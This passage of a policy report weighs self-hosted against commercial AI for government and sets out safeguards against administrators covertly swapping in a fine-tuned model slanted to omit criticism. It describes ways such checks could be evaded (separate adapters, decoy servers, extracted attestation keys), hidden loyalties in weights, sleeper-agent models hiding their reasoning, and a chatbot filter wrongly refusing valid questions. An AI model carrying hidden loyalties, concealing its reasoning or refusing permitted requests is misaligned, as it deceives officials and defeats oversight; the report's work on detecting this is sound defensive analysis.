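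The sample was not typical of the civil service, since 86% belonged to category A, the highest grade, 35% managed other people, and only about a fifth were beginners with generative AI. The number of answers from the finance ministry also fell by two thirds between December and June. If disappointed testers were the most likely to stop answering, the later results make the tool look better than it is.

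Of the testers surveyed, 65% would recommend the Assistant to a colleague, and 66% thought it saved them time. 56% said the Assistant led them to use foreign tools such as ChatGPT or Perplexity less often at work, although 57% thought other generative AI met their needs better. Both can be true, since an official can prefer ChatGPT but use it less out of caution about confidential files. However, officials who use foreign tools less often may still use them, and people surveyed by their own administration have a reason to understate their use of unauthorised tools.

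The timed tasks were a small experiment inside the focus groups. One group answered the emails without AI and then summarised the document with the Assistant. The other group summarised the document without AI and then answered the emails with the Assistant. Two people independently marked the results against a fixed list of criteria.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with the Assistant | Mark out of 20 without AI | Mark with the Assistant |
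|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a chain of emails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summarising six pages | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The average saving was 2.5 minutes on the emails and 5.4 on the summary, or roughly 12% and 16%. Nobody did the same task with and without AI, so each row compares two sets of about 16 volunteers, and a few fast writers in one set could account for much of the difference. Both groups also worked without AI first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the times. DITP warns that the results can't be generalised to all officials.

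Even a much larger version of this experiment would not have measured how choosing Mistral affected the Assistant's performance, because it compared using the Assistant with using no AI. The survey question about other tools compares products, but products differ in more than their models. ChatGPT may have had a stronger model, better web search or features the Assistant lacked. One tester complained that the Assistant's answers were sometimes short and lacked detail, and a line in the system prompt asking for brevity could cause that.

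To isolate the model's effect, DINUM would have to run two models behind the same interface, with the same prompt and document search, and have officials do the same tasks without knowing which model they were using. Its interface makes this fairly easy. Japan's planned blind comparisons come closest to this test, but they would measure which answers people prefer, not the quality of finished work.

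### A self-hosted model against a commercial one

In a Portuguese experiment published in 2026, Branco and colleagues compared two complete systems on a narrower job. One was their self-hosted chatbot, described earlier, which is built on Gervásio 70B, a Portuguese adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.3. The other was the assistant that a large technology company supplies for gov.pt, the Portuguese government's portal. Both search the portal's pages on some 2,300 public services.

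The team wrote 146 short questions and a longer, more confusing version of each. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. On the short questions, the self-hosted chatbot scored 4.14 and the commercial one 4.02. On the long ones, they scored 3.97 and 4.01. An open model, Llama 3.3, was therefore good enough for this job, even though it was ten months old when the team collected the commercial chatbot's answers in October 2025.

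The result needs caution because the judge was Llama 3.3, the model on which Gervásio is based, and it may have favoured answers phrased like its own. The differences of 0.12 and 0.04 points are also too small to decide a winner. The team doesn't know which model the supplier uses, and a company may well choose a cheap one for a public chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that a government can match a commercial service it was already buying, but not that it can match the best model on the market.

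Branco and colleagues describe the approach as a case for small models, but the version of Gervásio with 8 billion weights scored only 2.84 on the short questions, even with document search, while the 70-billion version scored 3.53 without it. The gap between sizes wasn't always so large. Without document search, Mistral's open model with 24 billion weights scored 3.25 and Llama's with 70 billion scored 3.29, so the European model was only slightly worse here despite being much smaller.

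The self-hosted system refused 6% of the questions it should have answered because its filter misclassified them as off-topic. It was also slow. With ten chips serving 100 people at once, some users waited around 30 seconds for 100 tokens, which is only a few sentences, and with 500 people the wait rose to 89 seconds. Slow answers can drive users to ChatGPT, just as weak ones can. Better serving software would probably shorten the waits, but at ten chips per 100 simultaneous users, 10,000 officials would need 1,000 chips.

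### Officials who go elsewhere

When an official pastes a draft into ChatGPT on a private phone, the government loses the benefits of self-hosting for that draft, and the ministry has no log of the exchange. Banning outside tools, as France did for ChatGPT, helps only if officials comply, and the ministry can't monitor their private phones.

The French surveys suggest how this could happen. Among 1,139 respondents, only 155 reported no obstacle to using the Assistant, and the most common obstacle was a lack of confidence in its answers. Finance officials also named errors more often than any other risk, at 76%. One manager said the tool generally saved no time because managers have to check everything. An official who has to verify every sentence will be tempted by any tool that seems to need less checking.

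None of this proves that a weaker model caused anyone to use ChatGPT. DITP didn't ask the 57% why they thought other tools were better, and it didn't publish how many officials had kept using them. Habit must explain some of it, since most testers had used AI before the trial.

Still, officials are most likely to go elsewhere when the official tool fails, which will happen most often on difficult work. A ministry could end up with full control over its routine letters while its officials use a foreign developer's model to help with a difficult memo on pension finances. Usage figures might not show this, because the routine letters would keep the message count high. The ministry would also lose more control as its model fell further behind newer ones, because officials who use those at home would notice the difference.

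Unauthorised use of a second model can reveal what the official assistant omits. A caseworker who asks it the earlier housing question might learn that offices sometimes use current income, and look for the missing circular. If every official has only one assistant, whoever runs it has no competitor whose answers could expose an omission. A ministry could keep this benefit without leaking data by offering models from two developers inside its own interface, but only if they don't share the same document search.

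### Which work needs the best model

A lag matters only for tasks that the best model can do but an older one can't do well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI couldn't yet automate its work, so even a ministry with the newest model would need people for jobs like these.

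The effect of a lag on judgement is harder to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The newest models may soon be worth consulting for advice that depends on judgement, while models a year behind are not.

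In the French trial, 71% of uses were requests to produce something, such as a draft, summary, translation or table, and 28% were requests for information or advice. A good older model should be adequate for most of this work. The sorting in the table below is rough, and a ministry should test it on its own files.

| Work | What a year's lag probably costs | How sensitive the material is | Sensible place to run it |
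|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, summaries, translations | Little | Varies | Own servers |
| Answers from regulations | Little, if document search works | Low, unless they concern a named person | Own servers |
| Sorting thousands of similar files | Little, after testing on a sample | Often high | Own servers |
| Rewriting old software | A lot | Varies | A vendor, if the code can leave |
| Finding flaws in the state's systems | A lot, because attackers may have newer models | Very high | Own servers, with the newest model the state can get |
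| Policy advice to ministers | Uncertain, and growing | High | Own servers, with a second model as a check |

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation, including in business back offices. A ministry could run this kind of work on its own model and send the few hard requests to a vendor, paying for the best model only when it needs one.

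Difficult work is often sensitive too, most clearly when it involves the security of the state's own networks. Open models lag most on cybersecurity, but a vendor that received the details of every flaw would know how to break in. Sending the hardest requests to the vendor would therefore reveal some of the state's most valuable secrets.

A ministry should therefore sort requests first by sensitivity and then by difficulty. It could mark whole files and applications as confined to its network and block the connection, so that the restriction doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For other requests, officials could choose the vendor's model themselves, with a notice that the text will leave the network. This is clumsier than software that picks a model automatically, but automatic sorting makes mistakes. The Portuguese chatbot's filter, which only had to recognise questions about public services,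 misjudged 6 of 42 questions outside its scope, some of which the team had written to confuse it. A router with the same error rate on confidential drafts would send about 1,400 of every 10,000 outside the network.

A mixed system also makes the ministry somewhat dependent on the vendor again. If the vendor withdraws its model, as Anthropic had to do with its newest models in June 2026, the letters and summaries continue, but the difficult work falls to the government's own model or to officials. The ministry should rehearse this by turning off the vendor's model for a day and recording which jobs fail. If staff can no longer do those jobs themselves, the ministry depends on the vendor far more than the small share of requests it sends there suggests.

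## Checks that could bind the administrators

Suppose an outside auditor tests and approves a ministry's self-hosted model in March. In June, the model's three administrators fine-tune a copy to leave the unions' objection out of its notes on the pension reform. One night they load the copy under the old name. Officials who log in the next morning see the same interface and have no reason to suspect a change.

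The administrators can edit the settings and most of the records, so a check on them needs at least one part they can't change. Engineers already use such checks for other software, but governments have barely begun to apply them to language models.

### What would reveal the swap

The simplest check is to publish the system prompt and every change to it. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the episode over South Africa, and outsiders could compare versions. Publication would expose an instruction to play down criticism of the ministry, unless the administrators published one prompt and ran another. It wouldn't expose the June swap, because the slant is in the weights and the prompt stays the same.

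A fingerprint of the weights, the kind of checksum described earlier, would expose it, because the auditor's fingerprints from March and July wouldn't match. In its 2025 report on coups, Forethought proposes that developers take a fingerprint immediately after training, store it in several safe places and check it regularly. SHA-256, for example, produces a fingerprint of 256 binary digits, so the chance that two different files share one by accident is about 1 in 10^77. At a gigabyte per second, even a 1.5-terabyte model takes 25 minutes to fingerprint.

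The auditor has to read the files directly, because administrators who report the fingerprint themselves could resend the one from March. They could also put the slant in a separate adapter without changing the approved weights, so the fingerprint should cover every file that shapes an answer, including adapters, the prompt and the software that runs the model. Even then, a match shows only that the files haven't changed since March. It wouldn't reveal a loyalty that the developer had already hidden in the weights.

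The model that answers officials may also differ from the file on the disk. An auditor can check this with hardware attestation. When the server starts, a protected part of the processor fingerprints the software, which then fingerprints the weights before loading them. The auditor sends a random number, and the processor returns it with the fingerprints, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the administrators from replaying an old report. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprints match those of the approved software and weights, that server is running the approved model.

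Attestation covers only the server being checked, so the ministry could keep one compliant machine for the auditor and send officials' questions to another. Apple's cloud service for AI prevents this by having the user's device check the server before sending a request, and officials' computers could do the same. Protecting the attestation keys is harder. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract them with equipment costing under $1,000. Companies developed this technology mainly to protect customers from the host, but a ministry that hosts its own model has that physical access. The ministry would also have to trust the chip maker, which is usually American.

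Requiring several bodies to approve each change could prevent the swap. The server would refuse to load a model without digital signatures from, say, the ministry, the state's digital directorate and the data protection authority. Forethought's report recommends multi-party permissions and a division of duties between teams, though mainly for AI companies. If each body independently had a 10% chance of approving a model it should reject, a bad model would get at least two signatures 2.8% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time. Requiring all three is safer, but any one of them could then hold up an urgent repair. These figures assume independent decisions, so they mean little if one minister appoints the heads of all three bodies. The administrators could also remove the signature check from the server unless attestation covers that software too.

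Protected logs would preserve evidence of the swap. In one common design, each entry is chained to the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here e_i is the new entry, H is the fingerprint function, ‖ joins two items, and h_i is the resulting fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the auditor receives the latest h_i each day, the administrators can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. They can still leave out an entry or write a false one from the start.

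The auditor could then rerun old questions on a stored copy of the March model and compare the answers. If the unions' objection appears in 90% of the approved model's notes and 10% of the altered model's, ten questions about the reform would probably be enough to reveal the change. The auditor should search for these questions by subject, because if one message in 200 concerns the reform, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about five.

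| Safeguard | Would it reveal the June swap, and to whom? | Who must cooperate | How it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts and changes | No | The ministry | The live prompt differs from the published one | Some AI companies publish prompts; French ministries' live prompts aren't public |
| Fingerprints | Yes, to the auditor at the next inspection | The ministry, by opening its files | A separate adapter, or a second copy of the model | Routine for software; proposed for model weights |
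| Hardware attestation | Yes, to the auditor or to officials' computers | The ministry and the chip maker | Requests go to another server, or someone steals the key | In commercial use; no government described here is known to use it this way |
| Approval by several bodies | It would block the swap, and the other bodies would learn of it if asked to sign | All the signatories | One person controls them, or the administrators disable the check | Routine in software development; proposed for model weights |
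| Protected logs | Yes, to an auditor who replays old questions | The ministry, and whoever stores the fingerprints | Missing or false entries | In use for website security certificates; proposed for government AI |

In most of these cases, the auditor learns about the swap first. If the auditor works for the minister who wanted the kinder notes, the auditor might not tell anyone else.

### An auditor outside the executive

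The Foundation for American Innovation argues for an outside auditor because the executive branch has a conflict of interest in testing government models. The American bodies that could test them, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and the agencies' own testers, all belong to the executive. The think tank argues that this gives the executive the means and a motive to plant a loyalty in the models it evaluates, because the access that lets an evaluator check a model also lets it influence the model's behaviour.

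This can happen without anyone giving an improper order. Companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants, and a developer that wants government contracts will notice which answers the evaluators prefer. The commentary cites the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The example shows that governments pressure companies, but not that any government has planted a loyalty in a model.

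The think tank proposes that Congress give the task to GAO, its audit office, or to a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a statutory right to test the models that government uses, including commercial ones. It would check whether they put the law and the Constitution above any executive official, then report to Congress and publish what it could. Until Congress acts, the think tank wants independent researchers to start with commercial models, which congressional offices already use.

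It also expects developers to cooperate, because a company under pressure to insert a loyalty could truthfully reply that auditors would catch it. That is too optimistic on current evidence, since auditors who could only question a model have usually missed hidden loyalties. The argument also doesn't apply when a government hosts its own model, because the administrators can make the change without a company. But a government that holds open weights can give an auditor full access without asking a vendor. It could also publish its fine-tuned models, as French administrations did with their early ones, so that anyone could test them.

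An outside auditor can have motives of its own. It will have to settle disputed cases about what counts as loyalty to the Constitution, and administrators will train their models to pass its tests. Giving the auditor a copy of the model but no access to the live system would stop it from planting anything in that system directly. Having two auditors write separate tests would reduce the influence of each.

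The auditor's independence is also a matter of degree. GAO answers to Congress, but the president nominates its head, and in 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget by about half. A Congress led by the president's party may not welcome an embarrassing audit. France's closest equivalent is the Cour des comptes, the state audit court. Its members have the job security of judges, but they couldn't get figures for AI spending in 2023 and 2024 from France Travail, the national employment agency, according to testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026). Government inspectors later published a total of €18.7 million for 2023 to 2025.

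### Forethought's proposals for other branches

An auditor can examine only the records that exist. Forethought's 2026 policy proposals would require comprehensive logs of the American government's AI use and make those logs federal records. GSA didn't treat conversations with its GSAi chatbot as federal records, and the US DOGE Service said its records belonged to a category that the president manages. The proposals would give an administration less freedom to set the rules for records of its own AI use.

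Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to a body outside the executive, such as a congressional committee or the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. This might catch a request to compile files on protest organisers. It would probably miss the June swap, because each note would look normal and only a comparison with the March model would show what was missing.

Forethought argues that AI systems should be easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and leave records automatically. The records are an advantage, but the written reasoning is less dependable. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, attempts to remove the hidden trigger from the "sleeper agents" described earlier instead led the models to hide their reasoning.

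A whistleblower might be more useful than software here. Forethought wants to let whistleblowers in national security work speak to Congress. A similar right for civilian staff would let each of the three administrators report the swap without going through the minister. Forethought's proposals would also give GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and help legislators and judges learn to use AI. Forethought thinks some of this could pass soon, because Congress must approve defence and intelligence bills every year and members can attach provisions to them.

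Secrecy is a serious objection in defence and intelligence, where even the existence of a tool may be classified. Forethought's 2025 report suggests giving full information to a limited group that includes legislators from all the main parties, and publishing redacted versions. The objection is much weaker for an assistant that writes pension notes, because an auditor can work from redacted logs.

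Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption, but reviewing a sample of logs needn't take much staff time. If France's million officials sent eight million messages a month, reviewing one in a thousand would mean reading 8,000. At five minutes each, that would take about 670 hours a month, or the work of four or five people. Finding people who can examine weights for a hidden loyalty would be harder, because AI companies want to hire them too.

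### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act could impose some of these checks on European ministries, but its main duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include tools that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that assesses housing claims could therefore qualify, although the Act exempts some tools that do only preparatory work. A general assistant that drafts notes on pension policy normally wouldn't qualify.

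Even the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them because technical standards and national supervision weren't ready. This amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as a benefits tool and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Separate transitional rules cover systems already in use.

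The Act calls an organisation that uses a system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, set out what a public deployer of a high-risk system will have to do:

- It must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system.
- It must keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
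- It must register its use in an EU database, and may not use a system that the provider has failed to register.
- It must tell people when the system helps to make a decision about them.
- Before first use, it must normally assess the effect on fundamental rights and send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act.
- If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend it and inform that authority.

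These duties would help an investigator, but none requires fingerprints, attestation or a second signature. At least at first, the ministry also decides for itself whether it has a risk to report.

A ministry takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or turns a general model into a high-risk tool. A ministry that built a tool for assessing benefits claims on a downloaded model would have to document it, run a quality management system, put the tool through a conformity assessment, and prove compliance to the authority on request. The original provider must supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

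Changing only the model triggers fewer obligations. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The June fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of that.

The Act can therefore apply indirectly to weights and prompts, when a change to either substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it gives the public no right to see them. It would require almost nothing for the pension notes that could expose the swap.

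### What French law opens to the public

French law goes further on public access, at least on paper. Lanna (2026), in *France*, lists four duties that mostly date from a 2016 law. An administration must publish general information about its algorithms, state when it has used one for a decision about an individual, explain that use if the person asks, and disclose source code. The first three apply to decisions about individuals, so they could help someone who was refused housing but not someone who suspects that ministers are reading slanted notes.

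The right to source code is broader. In 2024 a journalist asked France's education ministry for the code of an adaptive learning tool it was developing with a company, EvidenceB. The ministry refused, citing trade secrets. CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, sided with the journalist because the ministry had given no evidence for its claim. CADA's *Avis n° 20240340 du 15 février 2024* (2024) says that administrations may withhold code that would expose security weaknesses, but only temporarily and for specific reasons. It adds that they shouldn't normally use security to hide the parts that show how they make decisions.

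The opinion doesn't mention weights or system prompts, and no published ruling appears to settle whether the public can obtain them. The opinion defines source code as a program containing instructions for a processor, which doesn't describe weights well because they are learned numbers. But the law covers documents in any form that the state produces or receives in its public work, and it expressly includes instructions and circulars. A system prompt that a ministry wrote looks very much like an instruction. Weights that the state fine-tuned could also count as a document it produced, but Mistral's proprietary weights would probably be protected as a trade secret.

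CADA also confirmed that signed public contracts are open to anyone once the administration has removed trade secrets. A citizen could therefore ask for DINUM's contracts with Mistral and Outscale, which might show whether the state may inspect, alter or keep the weights.

Enforcement is weak. CADA only gives opinions, and an administration can ignore them until a court rules. CADA favoured publishing the algorithm behind Parcoursup, the university admissions system, but a court upheld the government's refusal on security grounds. Soizic Pénicaud, who co-founded a volunteer observatory of public algorithms, told the Assemblée nationale that administrations face no penalty for breaking the transparency rules. She also said that British officials prefer repairing security flaws to withholding the code.

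Citizens also can't ask about a system unless they know it exists. Pénicaud's observatory has listed 120 French systems, while the Dutch government's register has 1,384. According to Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*, the French text of the inspectorates' report, DINUM knows of more than 140 AI products in the state alone and doesn't claim that its list is complete. Letier, Mercier and colleagues want contracts to require auditability and traceability, and administrations to supervise their systems continuously. The Defender of Rights (2025), France's ombudsman, receives few complaints about algorithms, which it attributes to people seeing the decision but not how the administration reached it.

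Drafting assistants get even less attention. Pénicaud said people consider them harmless because an official checks the result, but cited a British study in which AI summaries of social work interviews understated women's health problems. CADA's *Rapport d'activité 2024* reports that requests about AI are still few, though CADA's president expected them to raise new questions soon.

CADA would struggle to handle many more cases. It received 14,721 in 2025, up from 11,361 the year before, with no extra staff, and took an average of 78 days per case, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*. An applicant can go to CADA only after the administration refuses a request or fails to reply within a month. Someone who suspected the swap, asked for the records on 15 June and got no reply could expect an opinion around 1 October. If the ministry deleted its logs after 30 days, as the central version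 of Britain's Redbox did, the June conversations would be gone by then. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have preserved them, but it doesn't apply to a system that only writes notes.
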